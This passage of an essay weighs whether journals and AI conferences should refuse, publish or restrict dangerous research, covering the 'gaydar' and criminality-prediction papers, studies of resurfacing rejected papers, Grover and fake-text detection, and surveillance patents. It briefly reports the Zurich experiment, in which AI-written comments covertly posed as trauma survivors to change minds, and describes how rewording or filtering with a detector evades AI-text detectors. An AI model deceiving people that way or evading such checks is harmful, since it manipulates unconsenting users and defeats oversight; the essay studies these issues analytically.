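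In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell challenged Wang and Kosinski's explanation for these scores. Wang and Kosinski thought the program detected face shape, which they linked to hormones before birth. The critics surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that straight women wore eyeshadow much more often than lesbians, and that gay men wore glasses more often than straight men. Guessing from eyeshadow alone identified the lesbian in a pair of women 63% of the time. Adding six more yes-or-no questions about things like make-up and hair length raised this to 70%, almost equal to the software's 71%. The critics also argued that straight men tend to photograph themselves from slightly below, which makes the jaw look larger.

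Kosinski and Wang reply that the outline of the face alone gave over 70% accuracy for men and over 60% for women. But the camera's angle also changes the outline, so this result is not conclusive. Their better reply is that the threat to privacy remains even if the program is only detecting grooming. *A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019) tested similar models on 20,910 new photographs from dating sites and got 68% accuracy for men and 77% for women. The claim about biology may therefore be unsound, but the software could still be misused, at least on pictures that people choose for themselves.

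Doubts about the data continued for years. *Gayface Data Replicability Problems* describes a 2022 reanalysis that questioned how Wang and Kosinski trimmed their sample to balance the groups. The critics reshuffled the data five million times and repeated the trimming after each shuffle. They could do this only because Wang and Kosinski had released anonymised data and code, although Vincent had complained in September 2017 that neither the program nor the pictures were available.

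### What acceptance added

Acceptance probably helped the study get into the news, given how much science journalists trusted peer review in 2017. But the subject would have made headlines anyway, and Kosinski also drew attention because he worked at Stanford and was already known for showing that people's Facebook "likes" reveal private traits.

In an unreviewed paper from late 2016, two computer scientists in China claimed that their software could recognise criminals from identity photographs with nearly 90% accuracy. Vincent describes the reaction as a "minor uproar" among AI researchers, much smaller than the one in 2017. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had considered such claims well outside the mainstream, but felt they had to answer them once a respected journal accepted a similar paper by a Stanford academic. This rough comparison supports the Montreal institute's view, but it does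 not show how much of the stronger reaction in 2017 was due to the journal's prestige, Stanford's prestige or public interest in sexuality.

The evidence on scrutiny is more mixed. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues complain that much of the early criticism concerned ethics and implicitly assumed that the science was valid. Stanford's business school used the journal's approval to defend the work in a statement that appeared with Kosinski (2017), *A Word from the Coauthor about a Recent Peer-Reviewed Study*. A senior dean added that publication lets other academics examine the methods.

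Public criticism of the Stanford "gaydar" study found problems that peer review had missed or tolerated. The data scientist Jeremy Howard (2017) published a detailed critique on 13 September, six days after the *Guardian* story. The New York Times' *Why Stanford Researchers Tried to Create a 'Gaydar' Machine* (2017) reported that dozens of academics and others had picked the study apart online. The journal's reviewers had already approved it, and the researchers had shown it to more than a dozen experts before submitting it.

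The critics worked from the posted draft months before the journal printed the paper, so print publication can't have prompted them. Acceptance may have helped prompt the criticism by attracting the press. But the criminality paper drew a widely shared rebuttal without any journal's approval, which suggests that experts will also examine an alarming preprint if they hear about it. If the journal had quietly rejected Wang and Kosinski's paper, the public might not have heard the exaggerated claim or the criticism. Companies and governments could still have built similar software, and Vincent quotes Howard's view that many organisations had probably already done so without publishing.

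The criticism did not change the journal's decision. One of its editors told The Outline that an "ethical review" was under way. The American Psychological Association, which publishes the journal, later denied to The New York Times that the uproar had led to such a review, saying there had been an extra step involving paperwork. According to Inside Higher Ed, the journal was concerned about the copyright of the photographs and how Stanford's ethics board had assessed the project. Some academics saw the check as a threat to academic freedom. The association finished the check in mid-September and cleared the paper. The check did not address the critics' main scientific objection, that the program might be relying on make-up and camera angles instead of the faces themselves.

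Later work did address it. The association's journal *American Psychologist* published *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images* (Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang, 2024), which used expressionless faces and controlled for how people presented themselves. This suggests that the public criticism had improved the researchers' methods. The criticism did not persuade them or the association to stop publishing research of this kind.

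## What becomes of refused and withdrawn work

If the psychology journal had refused the "gaydar" paper, its authors could have left the draft online or tried another journal. In the earlier model, *q* is the chance that a refused paper becomes public anyway. Nobody has measured *q* for papers that venues refused as dangerous, because there are so few. The closest substitute is the much larger set of papers that conferences rejected for ordinary reasons.

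### How often rejected papers resurface

Three studies from 2026 followed papers that ICLR did not accept, and their results seem to conflict.

| Study | Papers followed | What counted as a trace | Share traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | 24,900 from 2017–2025, including withdrawn papers | A copy on arXiv or in another indexed venue | 28.8% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Rejected papers from 2019–2025, without withdrawn ones | A later record in the scholarly literature | 70.2% |
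| Wang | 10,625 from 2017–2024 (except 2020), without withdrawn ones | A usable citation record | 69.8% |

The gap is large enough to change a decision. In the earlier example, 70% of refused papers surfaced, and accepting a paper was the better choice only if critics prevented at least about 69% of the harm from it. If only 29% surfaced, critics would have to prevent 87%.

Withdrawals explain part of the difference. Authors who get bad reviews often withdraw before the decision, and Huang counts their papers as rejected. According to *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, authors withdrew 20.9% of reviewed papers in 2023, 21.5% in 2024 and 25.2% in 2025. Most of these papers were weak. In 2025, authors withdrew 56.2% of the papers in the lowest-scoring tenth and 0.5% of those in the highest-scoring tenth. Weak papers probably resurface less often, which would lower Huang's figure,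 but not by enough to explain the whole difference. Withdrawals made up about 37% of the papers that ICLR did not accept in 2025. Even if none of them resurfaced and 70% of the others did, the overall rate would be about 44%.

Huang's own data also seem inconsistent with the low figure. Huang matched 27,843 of all 36,113 submissions to records in Semantic Scholar, a database that covers arXiv preprints. ICLR accepted only 11,213 papers, so at least 16,630 of the other 24,900 (67%) had a record. Huang also calculated a citation-based score for 13,716 rejected papers, nearly twice the 7,167 that supposedly reappeared. Huang does not explain how the separate search for reappearances worked, so readers cannot tell whether it used a stricter test or just missed many papers.

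The figures near 70% depend heavily on the databases behind them. Wang found citation records in the OpenAlex database for 97.3% of the rejected papers from 2021 but only 60.9% of those from 2022. In Ibrahim and colleagues' data, which draw on Semantic Scholar, the drop came a year earlier, from about 99% of borderline rejects in 2020 to about 75% in 2021. The databases' coverage probably changed, since researchers are unlikely to have changed their habits so abruptly and can't have done so in two different years. Wang also searched again for 150 rejected papers that had no confirmed match. Eight turned up elsewhere, 35 had no candidate match, and 107 remained uncertain. A missing record is therefore weak evidence that a paper disappeared.

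A record also doesn't prove that the authors published the paper again, because ICLR keeps rejected submissions online and some records may be for those submissions. Stricter tests give lower numbers. Ibrahim and colleagues did not count arXiv copies as republication. They followed 2,301 borderline rejects from 2019 to 2023 for roughly two and a half years each and recorded only 218 later publications, or about 9%. The true share is probably higher, since they may have failed to match some papers that did appear. Huang found just 280 papers that ICLR rejected one year and accepted in a later one.

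The three papers don't report enough to fully resolve the conflict, but Huang's conclusion that most rejected papers vanish looks wrong. An older search may give a better estimate of *q*, because NeurIPS did not publish its rejected papers and any copy had to come from the authors. Of 1,264 papers rejected in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found 427 in other venues and another 253 only as preprints or loose PDF files. That puts *q* at 54% or more, and preprints were less common then than they are now.

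Researchers whose paper is refused as dangerous may not respond as most rejected authors do. If reviewers thought the paper was good and the chairs refused it only because of the danger, its authors have more reason than most to try again, though they might also take the refusal as a warning and stop. ICLR's authors may also be unusual, since they know that a rejection there will be public. In the survey behind *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, 28.4% of authors said they sometimes avoid conferences that release rejected papers and their reviews.

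The authors' institution seems to matter too. In 2025, Ibrahim and colleagues traced 70.0% of borderline rejects that had an author from a top-25 institution, but only 60.3% of the others. When papers from less prestigious institutions did reappear, they landed in lower-ranked venues than expected given how much they had been revised. Refusal therefore seems to hide work from less prestigious institutions more effectively, regardless of which work is more dangerous.

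### What authors change after an ethics flag

A refused paper that resurfaces would do less harm if its authors fixed the problem first. Nishi and colleagues tested whether they do. They searched 185,194 public reviews of 47,893 ICLR submissions and found 2,498 submissions with an ethics flag, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. Authors often rename a paper before resubmitting it, so the researchers searched for later versions by surname and key terms as well as title. They narrowed 6,618 candidates to 601, read each pair of papers, and confirmed 446 resubmissions.

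For each pair, they found the reviewer's concern and compared the relevant parts of the two versions.

| What changed after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as the claims or the discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as the data or experiments | 5 | 1% |

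In the first two rows, which add up to 83%, the authors left the flagged methods and procedures unchanged. In the other 76 papers, they made changes such as removing information that identified people, obtaining consent, adding safety tests or changing who could get the data.

The share of these authors who ignored a real danger may be lower than 83%. Many flags are false alarms, as the NeurIPS ethics reviewers found in 2022, and Nishi and colleagues do not report checking whether each flag was justified. Changing the wording can also remove much of the harm if a paper's main danger is an exaggerated claim that software can spot criminals. But if the paper describes a working method for cloning voices, adding a paragraph about fraud does nothing to stop a fraudster. The 17% could also overstate the flags' effect, since some authors may have changed their methods for other reasons.

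Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers to learn more about the authors' reasons. Authors often made partial concessions in their replies while reviewers could still raise their scores, but some of those concessions were missing from the next version after the rejection. They do not say how often this happened, and they chose the 25 papers for variety, so the pattern may be less common among flagged papers in general.

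In most of the 25 cases, only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern, while the others wrote about technical problems. At least once, the reviewer who stressed ethics gave the paper a 6, higher than the 4s and 5s from reviewers who had not flagged it. An author who received such reviews could reasonably conclude that the paper was not rejected over ethics. The study is therefore better evidence about authors rejected for other reasons than about authors whose work a venue refused as too dangerous, especially since only four of the 25 cases concerned harmful applications.

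Three of the 25 authors agreed to an interview. The first said the resubmission was "mostly similar", with another table and more metrics, and thought reviews served "mostly to filter out papers". The second accepted several criticisms as fair and recruited 5,000 participants for another round of labelling, but the team also cut one disputed aspect and rewrote the introduction for computer scientists. This author called peer review an "editorial process" that gives reviewers power over "what stories get seen". The third rewrote the introduction and abstract, left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared review to a coin flip.

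Three people can't represent the field, and authors who felt ashamed that their work was flagged may have been less willing to talk. Still, the second interview suggests that review can hide part of a project while the rest continues, making the published paper look less troubling than the research behind it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute did not discuss this possibility.

### Making a flag follow the paper

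A flag raised at one conference normally has no effect at the next, where new reviewers may not notice the same problem. Nishi and colleagues propose that authors disclose earlier flags in confidence when they resubmit, giving the category of each concern and saying whether they changed the research or disputed the criticism. The new venue could then ask an independent ethics reviewer to look at the disclosure. The ordinary reviewers and area chairs would not see the old reviews or scores, or learn which venue had rejected the paper.

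There is a good reason for the secrecy. In 2020 NeurIPS required anyone resubmitting a rejected paper to declare what they had changed. *Prior and Prejudice* (2020) tested whether novice reviewers are harsher when they know a paper was rejected before, and *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* cites it as evidence that they are. Some authors in the later survey said that they, or a close collaborator, had revised a paper substantially and then received the old reviews again, word for word. Others worried that false criticisms would stay attached to their papers forever. A mistaken ethics flag could do the same damage if every later reviewer saw it.

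The proposal would make it harder for authors to escape a valid objection by changing conferences. It would not cover preprints or products, and it relies on authors to be honest, although a conference could check their answers against ICLR's public reviews. It would probably help most with problems that authors can fix, such as missing consent. If the method itself is dangerous, the second conference would still have to decide, as the first did, whether to publish it.

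Nishi and colleagues also want an ethics review before the full submission, while researchers can still change their data collection and experiments. That might prevent some harm that no later decision could undo, but reviewers would have to assess thousands of projects with less information about each.

### The projects that disappeared

Nishi and colleagues could not match 1,411 flagged papers to a resubmission, which is the largest gap in their study. Some authors may have abandoned their projects because of the flag, which would be the strongest effect a flag could have. The researchers acknowledge that they may therefore have underestimated the influence of ethics review.

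The result depends heavily on what happened to the missing papers. If they all resurfaced unchanged in places the search didn't find, the research changed in only 76 of 1,857 cases, or 4%. If they were all abandoned because of the flags, the flags changed or stopped the research in 80% of cases. Both extremes are implausible, but the study's data can't establish where the true share lies between them.

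Only 24% of the rejected and withdrawn papers were confirmed as resubmitted, far below the 70% that Ibrahim and colleagues traced. This doesn't show that flags make authors give up, because Nishi and colleagues used a stricter test, confirming every match by reading both papers. Many of the flags also came from ICLR 2026, so some authors had only had months to publish again. A fair test would be to run the same search on similar papers without flags and compare the results.

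### The paper that Springer had already rejected

The best-known rejected paper in this debate is *A Deep Neural Network Model to Predict Criminality Using Image Processing*, by two professors and a doctoral student at Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania. In early May 2020 the university claimed in a press release that their software, meant to help the police, could identify likely criminals from a photograph of the face with 80% accuracy and "no racial bias". On 6 May the humorous science site Improbable Research quoted the release in *Software that predicts whether you look like, and so will be, a criminal* (2020).

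The release also said that Springer would publish the paper in a book series, according to VentureBeat. The university took the release down after harsh criticism. One of the professors said that a more detailed version would follow, but the university later reissued the same text.

On 16 June the editor of the Springer series rejected the paper, and the authors learned of the decision on 22 June. On 23 June, according to Filter, the Coalition for Critical Technology published an open letter demanding that Springer withdraw the paper. More than 1,000 people signed it. Springer replied on Twitter the same day that it would not publish the paper, and on 25 June it told VentureBeat that "at no time was this accepted for publication".

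The refusal cannot have caused the attention, because people were criticising the work about six weeks before the editor's decision, and the public did not learn of that decision until the letter was out. The letter's signatories were campaigning against a publication that Springer had already stopped.

The effect of Springer's name is harder to separate from the effect of the claim itself. Some of the reaction did not depend on the publisher. A local television station, CBS 21, reprinted the press release, and Techdirt's *Harrisburg University Researchers Claim Their 'Unbiased' Facial Recognition Software Can Identify Potential Criminals* attacked the university for making such a claim without independent vetting. Its writer evidently did not treat a forthcoming Springer book as a guarantee of quality.

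The June campaign depended on the publisher. Its letter was addressed to Springer, and the coalition's *Who We Are* describes the paper as one example of a growing trend. Chelsea Barabas, who co-wrote the letter, told MIT Technology Review in *AI researchers say scientific publishers help perpetuate racist algorithms* (2020) that race science keeps emerging "because publishers publish it". A paper with no connection to a major publisher would have been a poor example for that argument. The university had in effect claimed Springer's endorsement before Springer had given it, which attracted critics as well as publicity. If Springer's account is right, it could have limited the confusion by saying in May that it had not accepted the paper.

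The refusal kept the evidence from the public. The university declined to give MIT Technology Review a copy of the paper, and Springer kept the reviews confidential. People could read the 80% figure and general objections to this kind of research, but outsiders could not check the method behind the number. This partly supports the argument that refusal hides work from competent critics. It also shows that a press release is enough to spread an unsound claim. Refusing one paper could not have suppressed the idea either, because there were two similar studies, from 2016 and 2020, which Improbable Research soon mentioned in a note after one person pointed them out.

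### The Zurich experiment

In another famous case, the researchers themselves decided not to publish. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum's users did not know they were part of an experiment. In some comments the AI posed as someone with relevant experience, such as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor.

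The moderators told the forum's users about the study in April 2025 and asked the university to prevent publication. The university at first resisted, arguing that suppressing the results would be disproportionate to their importance. Reddit threatened legal action, and after a public outcry the researchers said they would not publish. By then a draft was circulating, and news organisations had reported its main result, that the AI comments were three to six times as likely as human ones to change somebody's mind.

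Here too, the attention came before the decision not to publish. Most of it concerned the deception, which would have angered people even if the AI had persuaded nobody. So neither this case nor Harrisburg's is a good example of suppression creating an attention hazard.

Withholding the paper may still have been right. It denied the researchers a publication based on research on people who had not consented, and it may discourage others from trying the same thing. But it did much less to contain the result. Anyone planning a covert influence campaign could read that the method seemed to work. Peer reviewers never got to test the figure, for example by asking whether the human comments were a fair comparison, so forum moderators and others who defend against such campaigns were left with a striking number from an unreviewed draft.

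### Why famous refusals mislead

People remember the Harrisburg and Zurich cases because they made the news. When a refusal works, neither journalists nor misusers hear of the paper. Suppose conferences refused 500 dangerous papers and 495 of them attracted no attention. People could name only the five that became scandals, and anyone who reasoned from those five would conclude that refusal always fails.

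The two cases are unusual in other ways. A university publicity office promoted one before the editor had decided, and the other involved deceiving the users of a large public forum, who had good reason to complain. An ordinary paper on a better way to clone voices has neither feature. If a conference refused it and the authors posted no preprint, it might attract no attention.

However, hearing nothing more about a refused paper does not prove that the refusal worked. A company could build the method into a product without mentioning the paper, and a criminal who had seen a draft would not announce it. These failures would be as hard to see as the successes, so assuming that all the other refusals went well would not correct the bias that comes from looking only at famous cases.

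Outsiders can't do much to fill this gap, because NeurIPS normally keeps rejected papers private, including the few it refused on ethical grounds. Nishi and colleagues had to restrict their study to ICLR for the same reason. The conference organisers know which papers they refused and why. They could search for those papers a few years later, much as Cortes and Lawrence did for the 2014 rejects, and report how many had resurfaced and in what form, without naming any of them.

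## Whether publication helps misusers or defenders more

Once a dangerous paper is public, it may help people who want to misuse it, people who want to stop them, or both. The earlier model assumed a value for each effect. Shevlane and Dafoe try to explain what makes each effect large or small. They borrow the offence-defence balance from international relations, where it means how easy attacking is compared with defending, and apply it to a piece of knowledge.

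How much publication helps misusers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and, if not, whether they can understand and apply it. Some never read research or could not follow it. A paper may contain everything a misuser needs or only a small part, with the rest requiring money, equipment or further expertise. Knowledge meant for defence can sometimes help misusers too, as when they learn from a detection system's design how to evade it.

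Different parts of a publication help different people. An original insight is most useful to experts who could almost have reached it alone. Code helps people with less skill, and a trained model helps those who can't afford to train one.

Defenders may also already know about the risk, in which case publication helps them little. A warning is valuable if a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knew about this one, but redundant if there is a single obvious way to misuse the technology. If defenders didn't know, the benefit depends on how many more people start working on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to spread. A website's owner can fix the site in one place, but a solution that requires a new habit only spreads as millions of people each adopt it.

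Shevlane and Dafoe compare publishing a result with not disclosing it. But if a preprint is already online, whether a conference accepts the paper mainly affects how many misusers try the method and how many defenders look for a fix.

### Software flaws and human habits

Much of the case for openness in AI comes from computer security, where researchers usually warn the software's maker about a flaw before publishing it. Shevlane and Dafoe think this often works well because attackers may well find the flaw themselves, programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the problem completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users.

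Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned a large-scale attack using a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google's analysts believe the criminals found the flaw with the help of AI. Google worked with the tool's maker to disrupt the plan, and may have stopped it before anyone used the flaw.

Other weaknesses are much harder to repair. In 2003 the computer-security researcher Matt Blaze published a flaw in the master-key systems that hotels and office buildings use. He acknowledged that replacing the systems was the only complete fix, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publishing nuclear weapons research favors misusers even more, because the blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build better shelters.

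Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse is often closer to these cases, because AI can imitate people and exploit how they deal with each other. In 2019 criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. The "vulnerability" was employees' normally sensible habit of recognising their boss by voice. Telling everyone to be suspicious may also make people stop believing things that are true.

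"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) tentatively concludes that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. The paper supports this with examples but does not estimate the fraction. Some AI research concerns attacks on software, where patches still work. But the paper is right that researchers can't assume a fix will follow publication just because one usually does in computer security.

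### A cloned voice and a false claim about faces

Suppose a conference receives a sound paper on a better way to clone voices. Many misusers already have something similar. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied cybercrime forums and found wide discussion of voice cloning, though users disagreed about how well it worked. One seller of deepfake content wrote in early 2025 that real-time voice cloning helped win people's trust. A small improvement would do little for someone who already has such a tool. A large improvement, released with code that runs on an ordinary computer, could bring in many people who had found the older tools too difficult.

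Defenders hardly need published research to warn them about AI-enabled scams, because victims are already reporting them. Americans filed 22,364 complaints about AI-related scams in 2025 and reported losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The scams include fake profiles, fake documents and cloned voices, and the FBI thinks the true figures could be higher, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

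Voice-cloning fraud is difficult to prevent with technology. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that software to detect cloned voices might have to monitor people's calls, use a lot of computing power and sometimes flag genuine callers. A company could instead require staff to ring back on a known number before sending money, though nobody can impose that rule on every family. Defenders who rely on this rule need to know that a convincing fake is possible, but not how it is made. Fraudsters do need the method, so the technical details probably help misusers more.

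If a paper claims that software can recognise criminals by their faces, the people who do harm with it may be police officers who honestly believe the claim. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest in an appendix that their framework also applies to people who use a technology carelessly, without meaning harm. A police force might hear the claim from a salesman even if no journal published it, but a published paper gives the salesman evidence to point to. The police need no technical skill to act on the claim, only belief in it and the money to buy the software.

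For such unintended harms, Shevlane and Dafoe suggest fixing the technology itself, perhaps before publication. That makes sense for a text generator that produces insults, but it can't help software meant to identify criminals by their faces if a face doesn't reveal whether someone is a criminal. The only defence then is for a critic to show that the claim is wrong, and for the police to hear the criticism before they act on the claim.

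Critics need the data and method to refute a flawed paper well, so publishing those details helps defenders, even though the same kind of detail in a voice-cloning paper would help fraudsters. A refutation is also hard to misuse, but it is difficult to spread. A police chief may still remember the headline after a journal retracts the paper.

Papers sometimes cite a claim together with criticism of it. Hughes and colleagues cite a well-known MIT study reporting that 95% of business adoptions of generative AI had failed, and in the same sentence they mention that critics have attacked its methods and conclusions. Their readers see both, but a manager who saw only the 95% figure in the news might cancel a useful project.

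### Grover and the detection of fake news

Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington made the clearest early argument that release helps defenders. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) introduced their model Grover, which writes a news article to fit a chosen headline, date and website. When Grover rewrote articles from propaganda sites, paid raters found its versions more trustworthy than the originals, with an average score of 2.42 out of 3 compared with 2.19.

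Grover was also the best detector of its own articles. The team built it in three sizes, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). The table gives the share of single articles that each version correctly classified as human-written or machine-written.

| Detector | Articles by the largest Grover (1.5 billion) | By the middle one (355 million) | By the smallest (124 million) |
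|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Grover | 91.6% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Middle Grover | 79.5% | 91.0% | 98.7% |
| Smallest Grover | 71.3% | 79.4% | 90.0% |

At detecting the largest generator's text, GPT-2 scored 70.1% and Google's BERT scored 68.0%, both lower than the middle Grover, which is about the same size. Guessing would be right half the time.

Zellers and colleagues concluded that keeping generators private would leave "little recourse against adversarial attacks". In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers added that the largest version of Grover cost only about $35,000 to train, so a serious propagandist could build a bigger one, and that Grover was too limited to do much damage. The team published the code and the smaller models, gave the largest model to more than 30 research groups that applied, and released it to everyone several months later.

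The table also shows the argument's main weakness. Accuracy fell below 81% whenever the generator was larger than the detector, and Zellers himself expected real adversaries to use larger generators. Shevlane and Dafoe raise another problem, which is that a propagandist with a copy of the detector could use it to select articles that pass. When the team did this with Grover's articles, the selected ones were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many of them.

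Even a detector with 92% accuracy can be wrong about most of the articles it flags when few articles are machine-written. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 articles on a website are machine-written, and that the detector misclassifies 8% of each kind. It would catch about nine of the ten, but would also flag about 79 genuine articles, so roughly nine in ten flagged articles would be genuine.

Detectors have since become good at spotting text taken directly from a chatbot, but they remain weak once somebody rewords it. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) took 200 ChatGPT texts from each of two collections and had a small AI model rewrite them. Light rewriting tended to make the texts easier to detect, but heavy rewriting reduced the most easily fooled detector's success rate from 99.5% to 67.5%.

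Detection rates fall more when a person writes the original and an AI rewrites it. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) reports that two detectors tested in *ARB* (2026) caught 91–94% of unedited AI text but only 15–31% of human text that an AI had reworded. Missing the reworded text is a more forgivable error because it is partly human, but a propagandist could disguise a human-written article in much the same way.

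Some of the detectors' high scores may be unsound. *Humanized but Still True?* cites work by Voznyuk and Grabovoy, who found that differences in line breaks alone could separate human from machine text in several scientific collections. A detector could do very well on those collections without learning anything about writing, and a university that trusted it might accuse honest students.

Zellers seems to have been right that releasing Grover was not very dangerous. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that by 2026 propagandists were using Google's Gemini for ordinary tasks such as research and drafting, and had gained no breakthrough ability from it. They have little reason to use Grover when general-purpose models are so widely available. The release also seems to have helped defenders only modestly, since a detector trained on one generator's articles offers little protection against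 newer models and reworded text.

### From conference papers to surveillance patents

Misusers rarely say what they have read, but inventors often do, because patents cite earlier research. Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues used these citations in *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*, published in *Nature* in 2025. They collected papers from 1990 to 2020 from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, a leading conference on software that interprets images, and the patents that cited those papers. The collection had more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents, according to the publisher's release in Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*.

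Five times as many papers contributed to surveillance-related patents in the 2010s as in the 1990s. In a random subset of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people, such as their faces, everyday activities, homes or offices. Many papers called people "objects", which made this hard to notice. The United States and China produced by far the most papers that led to surveillance patents.

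This is good evidence that institutions absorb and apply research from a reputable venue. However, the 90% figure also covers uses other than spying, such as detecting pedestrians for driverless cars. The fivefold rise is in the number of papers, and some of it may reflect the conference's growth.

The patents also can't show what refusing the papers would have prevented. Kalluri and colleagues studied papers that the conference had accepted, with no similar rejected papers for comparison. If the conference had refused a face-recognition paper, an inventor might have found the same method in a preprint or at another conference and cited that instead. Microsoft produced more surveillance research than any other institution, according to Trinity College Dublin, where one of the researchers works. A company like that can patent its own invention without publishing a paper.

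Refusing publication might have mattered more for a university team whose method became known only through the conference. Testing this would require comparing patents that cite rejected papers with patents that cite accepted papers of similar quality. This comparison would still miss criminals and secret services, who have no reason to patent what they build.

### What criminals and state hackers draw on

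Hughes and colleagues examined a database of more than 100 million posts and messages from cybercrime forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. They report that new kinds of attack rarely begin there and come mostly from academics, security companies and government agencies, while ordinary cybercriminals rely on ready-made code, templates and services. The forum users they studied had mostly adopted mainstream AI products and used them for routine programming, spam websites and romance scams.

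Hughes and colleagues consider laboratory studies a poor guide to what criminals will do. A method that works for experienced researchers may be too expensive or awkward for a criminal to bother with when an old script works.

*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between talk and use on Dread, a dark web forum. The study analysed 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud communities. Generative AI had become a common subject in the communities where people share knowledge, but had little presence in those focused on later stages, such as forging documents and laundering money. Criminals may prefer not to describe their current work even on a hidden forum, so actual use could be higher.

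A technique can still spread even if only a few people understand it. On Dread, the 8.8% of users who were active in at least three stages of fraud wrote 48.4% of all posts and comments. Hughes and colleagues quote a seller who in 2023 offered AI-made nude images of real women for a dollar each, using a tool the seller had built with three partners. The buyers did not need to understand the technology, so when misusers can buy a service like this, the most important readers of a paper are the people who build the service.

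State-linked hackers have more expertise, and they too reuse what others publish. Google Threat Intelligence Group found them studying public records of known software flaws. Some attackers were experimenting with an online collection of more than 85,000 past cases, which a Chinese platform gathered between 2010 and 2016 from people who report flaws for rewards. Material gathered to make software safer had become useful for attack, as Shevlane and Dafoe warned could happen. But these examples involve records and tools, and none includes a hacker working from a conference paper.

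AI may be making technical skill less important for misuse. Anthropic reviewed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that skill no longer separated low-risk users from high-risk ones. But Hughes and colleagues found that beginners got little from AI coding tools, and that many were still complaining about the results in 2026. Both could be right, because Anthropic saw only the users it caught, while the forums Hughes and colleagues studied may attract beginners who need help. If AI systems become able to turn a paper into working software for anyone who asks, many more people will be able to misuse published research.

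Published research seems to reach misusers, mainly after somebody has turned it into a product or tool. The evidence is incomplete because reading a paper leaves no trace for threat reports to record. Hughes and colleagues also note that security firms have an incentive to exaggerate small experiments. Venues may matter more through the news coverage their papers get. In the forums, most discussion of using cloned voices and fake video to deceive people was about press reports, and reporters have long paid attention to what reputable journals accept.

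### Warnings without remedies

A dangerous paper would help defenders more if it included countermeasures. *Recognition Without Mitigation* examined how often papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks do this. Of 54 papers from 2023 to 2026, 57% acknowledged that the work could be misused, but only 15% reported a concrete countermeasure, such as restricting access to the code or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Counting general security advice as well raises the share to 33%.

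The researchers were much more careful about their own experiments than about misuse by others. In 91% of the papers, they described safeguards such as isolating the agent from other systems, which protect the laboratory but not the public once someone else has the code. In only two papers did they say that better AI models would make the work easier to abuse.

These figures cover only what the papers reported, so some authors may have warned defenders privately. The missing advice may also matter less than it seems, because only one paper reported a new vulnerability and ordinary precautions already help against known attacks. Still, 69% of the papers gave defenders no recommendations, which makes it hard to justify publication as a service to them.

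Peer review could in principle improve the advice papers give defenders, since reviewers can ask for a section on defences before they accept a paper. In this sample, the peer-reviewed papers gave defenders no better advice than the preprints did, but most of the peer-reviewed papers predate the stricter rules that security conferences adopted for 2026. USENIX Security now requires authors to list their countermeasures or, if they have none, the risks that remain, so an author could satisfy the rule by describing a danger accurately without offering a solution.

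## Publishing with details withheld or access controlled

An editor can do more with a dangerous paper than accept it in full or reject it. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that researchers can vary what they release, when, and to whom. Researchers already do this for practical and commercial reasons. Few always publish everything needed to run their systems, and they promote some results heavily and others hardly at all.

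The harm from a paper depends on how many people it reaches, how much they trust it, and how easily they can use it. The table shows which of these each option mainly reduces and what drawbacks the option has.

| Option | Mainly reduces | Cost to replication | Cost to fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay until defences are ready | Usability, because defenders have prepared | Outsiders cannot check the result until the delay ends | People told early get a head start |
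| Staged release, with a weaker version first | Usability, until the full version is out | Outsiders can test only the weaker version | People given the full version early have an advantage |
| Omitted details | Usability, mostly for less skilled readers | Others cannot repeat the work exactly | The original team keeps the knowledge to itself |
| Managed access | Usability, for anyone not approved | Only approved applicants can repeat the work | People without a recognised employer may struggle to qualify |
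| Publication with a critical commentary | Trust | None | A mistaken critique can damage the authors |

None of these measures does much to reduce a paper's readership. An editor who wants fewer readers could skip the press release and the prominent talk. That would not make the work harder to replicate.

Publishing a critical commentary with a paper is useful when the results are unsound. If a journal printed critics' objections next to a claim that software can recognise criminals, a reporter who opened the paper would see both. But a commentary doesn't stop anyone from copying a method that works, and a journal may use it to defend its decision to publish. In 2005 the US health department asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish a paper on how an attacker could poison the milk supply. The journal published it anyway, with an editorial arguing that open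 inquiry makes the public safer (Holtcamp, 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*).

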